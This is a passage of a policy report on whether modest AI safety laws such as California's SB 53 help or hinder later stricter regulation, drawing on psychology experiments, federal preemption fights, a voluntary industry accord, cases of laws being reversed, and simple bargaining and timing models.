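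Psychologists have found that the reverse tactic, making an unreasonably large request and then retreating to a smaller one, also works modestly well. Alexandre Pascual and Nicolas Guéguen compared the two tactics in a 2005 review of 22 studies and found no difference in how well they worked. An advocate of licensing could therefore cite experimental psychology as easily as an advocate of disclosure could.

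Legislatures also differ greatly from the people in these experiments. The usual explanation for the effect is that people who do a small favour begin to see themselves as helpful. A legislature has no single self-image, and its members change at elections. Participants usually get the second request within days or weeks, and no one pays them to refuse it. Legislators vote on strict AI bills months or years after modest ones, under pressure from party leaders, donors and companies that may lose money.

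The AI laws also came from different legislatures. Nobody in the Illinois House had voted for SB 53, so an earlier personal commitment can't explain why the chamber unanimously supported an audit. A better test would compare California legislators who voted for SB 53 with colleagues of similar politics who voted against it or weren't yet in office, and see whether the first group supports a later, stricter bill more often. Even then, legislators who always cared more about AI risk would be more likely to vote for both bills.

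## Do weak rules block stronger ones?

An early weak law might make a later strict one harder to pass in three ways. If the weak law is federal, it can bar states from passing stricter ones. It can make voters and officials feel that the problem has been dealt with. It can also give more bargaining power to legislators who want only modest change, because the weak law stays in force if they reject a strict bill. Campaigners can remove the legal obstacle by changing a clause in the weak bill, but they have much less control over the other two effects.

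### Overriding state law

Junk email regulation offers one clear American precedent. In 2003 California passed a law that would have barred companies from emailing advertisements to people without their consent. Before it took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies send them until the recipient asks them to stop. The federal law overrode most of California's. More than twenty years later, Congress still hasn't required consent.

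Congress has not yet done this to state AI safety laws, though politicians and at least one company have proposed it. The comparison below comes mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum, Roll Call, Stan and Hashim.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What its backers offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years and later five | Federal money for AI infrastructure, but no safety rules | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
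| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but states could lose federal funding | No safety rules | Frontier laws survived |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits every six months | Became the FRONTIER Act in July |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the scope unpublished | A duty to design against catastrophe, and a power to block models | No text published by mid-September |
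| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier safety laws | Outside evaluations, and a power to ask a court to block a model | Anthropic promised revisions |
| Three federal bills, December 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable | Pending |

In eighteen months, proposals went from offering some infrastructure money in exchange for an override to offering a federal power to stop a model's release. The strictest bills then dropped the override altogether. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

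Members of both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium, including forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated the five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it left children and performers exposed. But fewer senators wanted states to regulate AI than the final vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had clearly lost, but his position hasn't changed. In September 2026 he said that federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

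An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so President Trump's order of December 2025 relied on the threat of withholding federal money. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The Texas example is doubtful because legislators there narrowed and passed the state's main AI law six months before the order. The threat didn't stop New York and Illinois from enacting their frontier AI laws.

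The June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was a much more serious offer. It would have replaced the three states' frontier laws with federal duties that were stricter in some ways. Licensed auditors would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, which goes further than Illinois's audit. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards. But developers would normally have had 15 days to report an incident, much longer than New York and Illinois allow.

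Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling, and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

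Steinhauser's test is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what an override would remove. The draft was supposed to spare laws on how companies use or sell AI. But the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that a state chatbot law might require changes to how a developer trains or tests a model, and a court could then treat it as a law about development. An advocate who cares only about catastrophic risk might accept losing the chatbot law, but a children's charity probably wouldn't, so they would be on opposite sides of a bill that both might otherwise support.

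The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, kept the aim of a uniform national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's December version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had not formally joined it, but he and Trahan were still talking. If overriding state laws was what attracted Republicans, dropping that provision may have made the bill safer for states but less likely to pass.

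The dilemma became harder in September, when Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, which no state has. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court. The main dispute in the Senate negotiations was over who would test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Someone worried about extinction could reasonably give up three disclosure laws for a reliable federal veto, but not for one that depended on tests the companies controlled.

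Anthropic's draft carried the greatest risk of lock-in. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them or defined a safe model. To stop a release, the department would have had to persuade a court, which would have given no special weight to its judgement. State legislatures and courts could not have suspended a model over catastrophic risk. Only Congress could have tightened the rules. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later conceded that the override was "not precise enough".

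The June draft was less rigid. The Commerce Department could have written rules to implement it, officials would have recommended updates to its definitions every year, and the override would have ended after three years. Three years is short for a federal law, but it could cover the entire critical period if dangerous systems arrive before 2030. A modest law is much less likely to cause lock-in if an agency can strengthen it and states can exceed it. An advocate with little influence over a bill's main contents might do more good by fighting for those two provisions than for slightly more detailed safety plans.

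### Does a small measure make people complacent?

The foot-in-the-door experiments give some support to starting small, but other experiments suggest that a small measure can make a large one seem unnecessary.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in six experiments, published as *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). Their small measure was a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Households would get renewable electricity unless they asked for something else. This would cut emissions less than a carbon tax, but would also cost people much less. The researchers compared support for the tax when the nudge was available and when it wasn't.

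People supported the tax less when they could also have the nudge. One of the six experiments tested people involved in policymaking, so the result doesn't come only from members of the public who rarely think about climate policy. Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much sacrifice. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the effect disappeared, and support for the nudge did not fall.

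That last result suggests that campaigners can back a modest AI law without weakening demand for a strict one, provided they say plainly how little the modest law will do. Politicians usually describe a law they have just passed as historic, but an advocacy group that wants a stronger law later has good reason not to do the same.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz studied a case closer to AI companies' promises. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), they asked whether companies could prevent strict environmental laws by making modest voluntary improvements. In their experiments, voters, environmental activists and government officials read about companies' voluntary programmes to reduce environmental harm. The researchers then measured how much participants still wanted the government to regulate.

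Modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict regulation in all three groups, even though activists and officials should be harder to satisfy with a company's promise than voters with little interest in the subject. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A promise from one AI developer should therefore do less to discourage legislation than a joint promise from all the leading ones.

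Related research gives a mixed picture. In *Household Behaviour Crowds Out Support for Climate Change Policy* (2017), Seth Werfel found a similar effect in survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. Participants who first reported what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster were then less willing to support a carbon tax. In *Costly Distractions* (2023), Hagmann, Loewenstein and two colleagues ran two experiments with 1,800 people. Participants who read about policies aimed at individual behaviour became more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem and less likely to look to organisations.

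Other studies found little or no crowding out. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber concluded in *Moderating Spillover* (2021) that focusing on personal green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2021) asked Americans to vote in a hypothetical referendum on a carbon tax, after telling some of them about solar geoengineering, a possible way to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Learning about it did not reduce support for the tax and may have raised it, even though geoengineering could easily have seemed like an easier alternative.

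A weak measure can reduce support for stronger ones. This seems more likely if people think the weak measure will work, or if it shifts responsibility away from government. An AI disclosure law might not have that effect, since companies would keep revealing unsettling facts about their models. An industry promise to hire auditors seems more likely to reduce support, because it sounds more like a solution.

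Most of these experiments are also limited because they measured what people said shortly after reading a description of a policy. A real law comes with years of news coverage, and an alarming incident could easily outweigh any reassurance the law gave. Most voters never hear about a law like SB 53, so it can't make them complacent. Polls showing that most Americans want more AI regulation are therefore only weak evidence against crowding out.

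No published experiment seems to have tested this effect with AI rules, although one would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell a random half of participants about SB 53 or a voluntary industry accord, then ask everyone whether the government should approve models before release. They could also tell some of the first group about the measure's limits, to see whether that removes any effect. Legislative staff would be the most useful participants, since a bill's passage depends much more directly on a few hundred politicians than on public opinion.

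### Today's law is tomorrow's fallback

Even if a modest law made nobody complacent, it could still make a stricter one harder to pass. Legislators compare a bill with what will happen if they reject it. A moderate may accept a bill much stricter than they would like when the alternative is no law at all, but may reject the same bill once a tolerable law exists.

In *Dynamics of Policymaking* (2017), Peter Buisseret and Dan Bernhardt asked when a politician who could get a policy change now should hold back. In their model, one politician proposes a policy and another can veto it. Both know that whatever they agree on becomes the starting point for the next round, but they don't know who will hold either position then.

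Suppose we score AI laws from 0 (no law) to 10 (full licensing). Reformers want 10. The senator with the deciding vote wants 4, and will support any bill at least as close to 4 as the existing law is. With no law in place, reformers could pass an 8, because 8 and 0 are equally far from 4. But if they had already passed a modest law that scores 2, the most the senator would accept is 6.

Passing the modest law therefore costs reformers two points of strictness later. In return, they get some protection now, and they keep it if they lose control of the agenda. (Their opponents couldn't weaken the law, because the senator prefers 2 to anything lower.) Suppose the modest law would be in force for one year before the next Congress acts, and whatever follows would last four years. Multiplying strictness by years gives these average results:

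| Chance that reformers control the next agenda | Accept the modest law now | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 16 |
| 80% | 22.8 | 25.6 |

In the first row, accepting gives reformers 2 points in the first year, then either 6 or 2 points a year for four years, an average of 4. Refusing gives them nothing in the first year, then either 8 or 0 points a year for four years, also an average of 4. They should therefore accept, since they gain 2 points in the first year. When their chance of controlling the next agenda is 80%, the possibility of getting 8 points a year is worth the risk of getting 0. In this example, refusing becomes the better choice when that chance is above 62.5%.

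The deciding senator's views matter as much as control of the agenda. If the senator came to want 7 instead of 4 after an alarming incident, reformers could get a 10 with or without the modest law, so refusing it would have gained them nothing. If the senator wanted no law at all, refusing would also gain them nothing, because no stronger bill could pass. Refusing a small gain makes sense only if the deciding legislator will probably want moderate reform and reformers will probably control what comes to a vote.

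The model also gives a reason not to ask for too much. If reformers pass a law worth 8 and then lose power to people who want no regulation, the senator, who still wants 4, would accept any proposal down to 0. If the reformers had settled for 5, their opponents could have reduced it only to 3. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that a politician may want to hold back either when future leaders are likely to favour reform or when they are likely to oppose it. When the future proposer and veto-holder are likely to disagree, the politician should usually take what is available.

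The United States is about to enter that last situation. Hashim and colleagues report that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, so supporters of stricter rules will probably have more influence over which bills get a vote. But Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. On this reasoning, advocates should accept a modest federal law in 2027 if it leaves states free to go further. Waiting for a friendlier president could produce a stricter law, but it would mean at least two more years without federal rules.

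Opponents of strict rules can use the same reasoning. If they expect to lose power, they can pass a mild law first so that the next government has to bargain from it. Gold (2026) reported in October, in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. Anthropic was circulating its draft that month. The timing is consistent with this strategy, but it is weak evidence of the company's motives, since Anthropic had supported federal disclosure rules since 2025, when Republicans were firmly in control.

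The model leaves out some ways in which a modest law could help. It assumes that a law doesn't change people's preferences, but incident reports might persuade the deciding senator to want stricter rules. It also assumes that each negotiation involves only one government. When Illinois negotiated its bill, the fallback was having no frontier law of its own, rather than California's law. That may be one reason Illinois went further so easily.

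California will be a better test of the bargaining problem, because its legislators can now reject a stricter bill and still keep SB 53. In October Hashim thought stronger state laws were imminent, and even OpenAI had asked California to expand its safeguards. If the state doesn't strengthen SB 53 despite a year of alarming incidents, and moderates defend the existing law as good enough, that would be fairly strong evidence of lock-in.

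### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The commitment is not a law, so it can't override one, but it could reduce demand for legislation or become the fallback in later negotiations.

According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company promised to do four things:

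- monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure the company deals with any problems

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some companies had already done or promised some of this. Nobody announced a way to enforce the promises, which Trump called "morally binding".

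The accord had no dates until December, when, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce timetables for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board review. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

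There is some evidence that the accord displaced legislation. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's principles and declined to commit to any bill. Hours earlier, Cruz had blocked a Senate bill from Mark Warner that would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching some of the largest stock market launches in history would really regulate themselves.

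But the accord probably didn't cause Cruz's objection. He complained that Warner's bill gave the board too much authority and didn't address state laws, and the White House published the accord only later that day. Congress was already stuck. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump opposed regulation. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Johnson had another excuse for inaction, saying that technological change had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete.

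The accord might instead prepare the way for legislation. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, thought that working out which rules companies could follow voluntarily might lead to some sort of certification. If the companies meet the December deadline, several auditors will have frontier AI clients at least a year before Illinois's audits begin. Trade groups would then find it harder to argue, as they did in Illinois, that nobody is qualified to do the audits.

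The companies, however, are choosing their own auditors, and the accord sets no detailed standard for the audits, so Congress could turn a lenient system into law if it later makes these arrangements compulsory. Auditors who do well under that system might then join the companies in opposing a stricter one. People who hope to codify the accord should therefore ask Congress to require independent licensing of auditors and published audit results, not just to make the current promises binding.

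Supporters of light regulation already see the accord as an alternative to law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thought it left some questions unanswered. As his reaction shows, politicians can see the same audits as either the beginning of regulation or a reason to avoid it.

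Earlier voluntary promises have had mixed results. In July 2023 President Biden announced commitments from leading AI companies, including a promise to test their models for dangers before release. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow. According to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The executive order came three months later, but Congress has still not passed the legislation.

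State legislators made more use of a later promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and in 2025 SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory in California. The voluntary promise probably made the requirement easier to defend, since developers could hardly call it impossible. It may also have kept the requirement modest, because legislators copied a practice that companies already found tolerable.

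Almost all the leading American developers signed the accord, and Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that voluntary action reduces demand for regulation most when participation is that broad. This gives campaigners some reason to worry, but demand doesn't seem to have collapsed so far. Within ten weeks of the accord, members of Congress put forward three bills that would let the government block models. A poll released in December by Transformer, Hashim and colleagues' publication, found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Demand might have been stronger without the accord, but the accord clearly didn't end the push for strict rules.

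The deadlines will soon provide better evidence. If a company misses one and the White House does nothing, advocates will have a simple argument for making the audits compulsory. If every company meets them, the new Congress will have to decide whether that is a reason for or against passing a law.

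## Are strict rules reversed more often?

*After Enactment*, a 2010 article by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked all 2,059 federal programmes that the United States created between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, it found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, though researchers had once assumed that government programmes were almost impossible to end. These changes were more common when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. Eliminations also jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration.

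New programmes were the most vulnerable. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At 4.5% a year, about 87% of programmes would remain intact after three years and about 63% after ten.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amended significant laws. Congress was more likely to amend a law passed under divided government, when different parties control the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress. It was also more likely to amend a law if the House and Senate disagreed ideologically when it passed. A summary of their later research, posted on the grant database Grantome, reports the same result for divided government.

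This may worry campaigners, because the next federal AI law may well come from a divided government. Trump is still president and Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Hashim and colleagues. But Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it. If Congress passed a modest AI law and tightened it three years later, the law would look short-lived in their data, even though its supporters would welcome the change.

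Neither study compares strict laws with modest ones. Most of the programmes that Berry and his colleagues followed provide money or services, so the 4.5% figure may differ greatly from the risk for a licensing law. The studies are better evidence that the parties in power affect how long a law lasts, whatever it requires.

### The strict bills that never pass

Even a study that measured strictness would face a selection problem. Strict rules usually become law only when they have unusual support, perhaps after a disaster. Most strict proposals fail, and legislators weaken others until they are modest. For example, New York's frontier AI bill lost its audit requirement before the governor signed it, so a researcher who counted only enacted laws would record it as modest.

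Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, describes a common claim that when several institutions must agree to a law, fewer laws pass and those that do are more moderate. Congress does seem to filter out a lot:

- Curry and Lee, in *Non-Party Government*, examined all laws enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that recent ones had almost as much support from both parties as those of the 1970s.
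- Majority parties set 254 priorities over 30 years but had only 10 clear successes without help from the minority party, according to Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?*, which reports on the same research.
- Edwards, Barrett and Peake, in *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government*, found that important bills fail more often when the parties share power.

Suppose legislators propose 100 strict bills and 100 modest ones. Ten strict bills pass, and later governments reverse two of them. Fifty modest bills pass, and later governments reverse ten. A fifth of the laws in each group are reversed, but only 8 of the strict proposals become lasting laws, compared with 40 of the modest ones. A campaigner choosing what to propose needs to compare these totals rather than the reversal rates.

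The ten strict bills that passed probably also had more support than the ninety that didn't. If campaigners forced an eleventh through by a single vote, it might be much easier to repeal than the other ten.

Law firms and newspapers report in detail when lawmakers weaken or repeal a landmark law, but hardly anyone notices when an agency stops enforcing a reporting duty. A list of famous reversals will therefore include too large a share of strict laws.

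### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Some of the most demanding, which apply to "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into other products. These dates come from EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the Council, which represents the EU's member governments.

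The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards and the national systems for checking compliance were late. Companies would have had to meet the duties without the guidance they had expected, at a higher cost. Politics mattered too, since the Council presented the delay as part of a campaign to simplify European rules and make the economy more competitive. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported that legislators wanted to finish before August 2, when the existing duties would otherwise have applied.

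The same regulation also weakened one of the Act's mildest rules and added to its strictest ones. Companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they only have to take measures to support this. From December 2026, the EU will also ban outright AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, an article on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, companies got less relief than expected apart from the delay.

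The EU permanently weakened a mild duty, postponed some strict ones and added even stricter ones, including a ban on apps that undress people in photographs. The postponed duties needed standards, trained assessors and national offices that did not yet exist. A ban needs much less preparation, and few companies wanted to defend these apps.

The postponed duties also concern how organisations use AI more than how developers build frontier models. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, and the Council mentions no delay to them in its statement. The EU's retreat is therefore only indirect evidence about frontier safety rules, though critics of strict AI rules often cite it.

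### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado is a clearer example of a strict law being reversed. In May 2024 it became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a home or medical care. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite "reservations" and called for revisions before it took effect.

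Colorado legislators failed to amend the state's AI law in the regular session of 2025. That August, they postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. On May 9, 2026, they passed a replacement. This had taken two years and three sessions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Governor Polis signed the replacement five days later, so the original law never took effect. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

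The replacement made four main cuts:

- It removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).
- It ended the requirement to assess a system's likely impact, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains.
- It reduced how much developers have to disclose.
- It exempted advertising, clerical work and other routine uses. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes both this change and the cut to disclosure.

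People affected by automated decisions will still get notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions, a way to correct mistakes and meaningful human review. On the report's ladder, Colorado moved most of the way from the fourth step, binding standards, down to disclosure.

Goodwin links the change to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and to the EU's delay, which together helped prompt a bipartisan committee that recommended the new text. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* also cites industry criticism and a federal lawsuit, after which the state's attorney general promised not to enforce the original law that summer. A pending challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could delay the replacement too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

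Trump's executive order of December 2025, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center credits with the retreat, can be only part of the explanation. Polis had asked for changes nineteen months before the order, and legislators had already postponed the law once.

A change of party doesn't explain it either. Democrats controlled the legislature throughout, and the same governor signed both laws. The replacement had broad support from both parties, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws. Because the original law had not taken effect, nobody had used it to challenge a decision, and few companies had much invested in keeping it.

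### Mild rules that disappeared

President Biden's executive order on AI was mild, but Trump still revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025. The order's legal form and Biden's party explain the revocation better than its strictness does.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces the more varied fates of rules on the federal government's own use of AI. In December 2020, near the end of Trump's first term, the government told agencies to list the ways they used AI. A 2024 memorandum under Biden added notices to affected people, a chance to opt out, human review and appeals. Trump's April 2025 replacement kept the lists, human oversight and appeals but dropped the notices and opt-outs.

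Notices require less of an agency than appeals do, so strictness can't explain why the notice requirements were dropped while the appeal requirements were kept. The lists may have lasted because they began under Trump and because Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

### What the Affordable Care Act lost

The Affordable Care Act is the health insurance law that President Obama signed in 2010. No Republican voted for the final bill, and Congress tried to repeal the law more than 70 times in its first decade. Its many provisions passed in the same way with the same party behind them, so legal form and party alone can't explain why they fared differently.

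The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. Many economists thought the requirement was essential, because healthy people might otherwise wait until they were ill to buy insurance, which would raise the price for everyone else. In December 2017 Congress cut the penalty to zero. Scheffler (2024) reports evidence that premiums and the number of uninsured people rose as a result.

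Congress also repealed a tax on generous employer insurance before it took effect, along with taxes on insurers and medical devices. It abolished a board meant to limit health spending. A public insurance programme for long-term care ended even sooner, after the Obama administration itself decided in 2011 that it was unaffordable.

The expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, did better. The Supreme Court made it optional for states in 2012, and ten had not adopted it by July 2023, which left about two million poor people without coverage. But it survived the repeal attempts of 2017, when millions of people already had the insurance and hospitals and state governments relied on the money. The last attempt that summer failed when Senator John McCain, a Republican, voted against his party. The expansion isn't completely safe, since Congress added a work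 requirement for many recipients in July 2025.

Strict rules can survive as well as benefits. The law's ban on insurers turning away sick people or charging them more is a strict rule on a powerful industry, and it survived. Anyone with a chronic illness could see what they would lose without it. Most of the provisions that disappeared had obvious costs but less noticeable benefits.

An AI licensing law would have more in common with the provisions that disappeared, since few people would notice its benefits.

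Scheffler argues that the law's sponsors often had to choose between passing it and making it last. Some compromises that got it through Congress later weakened its public support or exposed it to lawsuits. Sponsors of an AI bill face a similar choice when legislators offer votes in exchange for a late start date, which gives opponents more time to attack the law before anyone benefits.

### How the Clean Air Act lasted

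The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by about 90% within five years. Manufacturers said they couldn't do it. The bill passed with one vote against it in the House and none in the Senate, and President Nixon, a Republican, signed it. Few AI bills are likely to get that much support, so the Act's long life is weak evidence of what would happen to a strict AI law that barely passed.

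The law survived, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Congress postponed its car limits several times. The full limits took effect only in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Even so, the law had led manufacturers to fit catalytic converters to most new American cars by 1975, and once they had redesigned their engines and exhausts, they had less to gain from repeal. Congress strengthened the law in 1990, after an impasse that Edwards and colleagues put at 13 years.

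Two rules that the Obama administration made under the Clean Air Act show how much compliance spending can affect whether a rule is reversed. One limited mercury emissions from power stations. Electricity companies had spent more than $18 billion to meet it by 2018, when their trade groups asked the Trump administration to leave it in place. In 2020 the EPA withdrew the legal finding behind the rule but kept the limits.

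The other rule, the Clean Power Plan, would have cut carbon dioxide from power stations. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 before companies had to comply, and the EPA repealed it in 2019. Both rules were strict and came from the same administration, but only the mercury limits had already cost companies a lot of money. (The Clean Power Plan also relied on a more ambitious reading of the law, which made it easier to challenge in court.)

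### Weighing the four predictors

The table compares six of these rules. The third and fourth columns show whether a party hostile to the rule gained power and whether companies had already paid to comply.

| Rule | Legal form | Hostile party gained power | Companies had paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties (strict) | Statute | No clear change | Some had | Postponed |
| Colorado's 2024 law (strict) | Statute | No | Little | Replaced by a milder law |
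| Biden's AI order (mild) | Executive order | Yes | Little | Revoked |
| 1970 limits on car pollution (strict) | Statute | No, both parties backed it | Yes, by 1975 | Postponed, then met |
| Mercury limits (strict) | Agency rule | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Clean Power Plan (strict) | Agency rule | Yes | Little | Repealed |

Partisan ownership has the best statistical support, because Berry and his colleagues found the link with party control across about two thousand programmes. It also fits the revocation of Biden's order and the long campaign against the Affordable Care Act. But in Colorado, a party retreated from its own law. So in California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats passed the frontier safety laws, opponents may not need to win an election to weaken them.

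Legal form mainly affects how quickly a reversal can happen. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, while repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's survival depended on its features and on later changes in the political climate. Although executive orders are easy to revoke, most never have been. AI rules are at greater risk than most because the two parties' presidents have disagreed about them.

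Compliance spending seems to best explain why some strict rules survive a hostile government, but the evidence comes from a few cases, and cause and effect are hard to separate. Companies are unlikely to spend much to comply with a law they expect a government to repeal, according to the summary on Grantome. Colorado companies had good reason to wait, because their governor had asked for changes to the law on the day he signed it. Heavy spending may therefore be partly a sign that companies already expected a rule to last.

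Strictness predicts outright repeal poorly in these cases, but it may predict delay better. The EU, Colorado and Congress all postponed strict duties that companies said they weren't ready to meet. Strict rules usually take longer to prepare for, which gives opponents time to organise and a reasonable excuse to ask for more time.

Strict AI laws are therefore probably most vulnerable after they pass but before companies have paid to comply. Illinois will soon provide a test. Its incident reports start in January 2027 and its audits in 2028, and a legislature controlled by one party passed both requirements in the same statute. If legislators postpone the audits but leave the incident reports alone, neither party nor legal form could explain the difference.

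## How the time left before dangerous AI changes the choice

Campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a year or two often favour strict rules, because a modest law would have little time to lead to anything stronger. This report uses its own small model to illustrate how far that reasoning holds. The model's numbers are guesses loosely based on the evidence in earlier sections.

### A simple model

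Suppose the critical period starts T years after a law passes, and the only thing that matters is how much protection is in force on that day. A strict law gives full protection, which scores 1. A modest law scores 0.15, because a published plan or a whistleblower might prevent a few disasters. The other assumptions are:

- The strict law has a 20% chance of passing, and the modest law has a 70% chance.
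- The strict law faces a repeal rate of 0.25 a year, which works out to a 22% chance of repeal in the first year. The modest law's rate is 0.05, or about 5% in the first year. "Repeal" here includes dilution and non-enforcement.
- Legislators upgrade the modest law to full strength at a rate of 0.10 a year, or about a 10% chance in the first year.

A law with a constant repeal rate k survives T years with probability e^(−kT). The expected protection from each strategy is therefore:

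- Strict: 0.2 × e^(−0.25T)
- Modest: 0.7 × e^(−0.05T) × [1 − 0.85 × e^(−0.10T)]

The part in square brackets is the average protection from a modest law that survives. It starts at 0.15 and rises towards 1 as an upgrade becomes more likely. For example, after two years there is an 18% chance that legislators have upgraded the law, so its average protection is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.15, or about 0.30. The chance that it passed and survived is 0.7 × 0.905, or about 0.63. Multiplying this chance by the average protection gives about 0.19.

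| Years until the critical period | Strict law | Modest law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.292 |

The strict law is better only if the critical period starts within about a year. Beyond that, the modest law's advantage grows quickly, and if the period starts in five years, the modest law is worth more than four times as much as the strict one.

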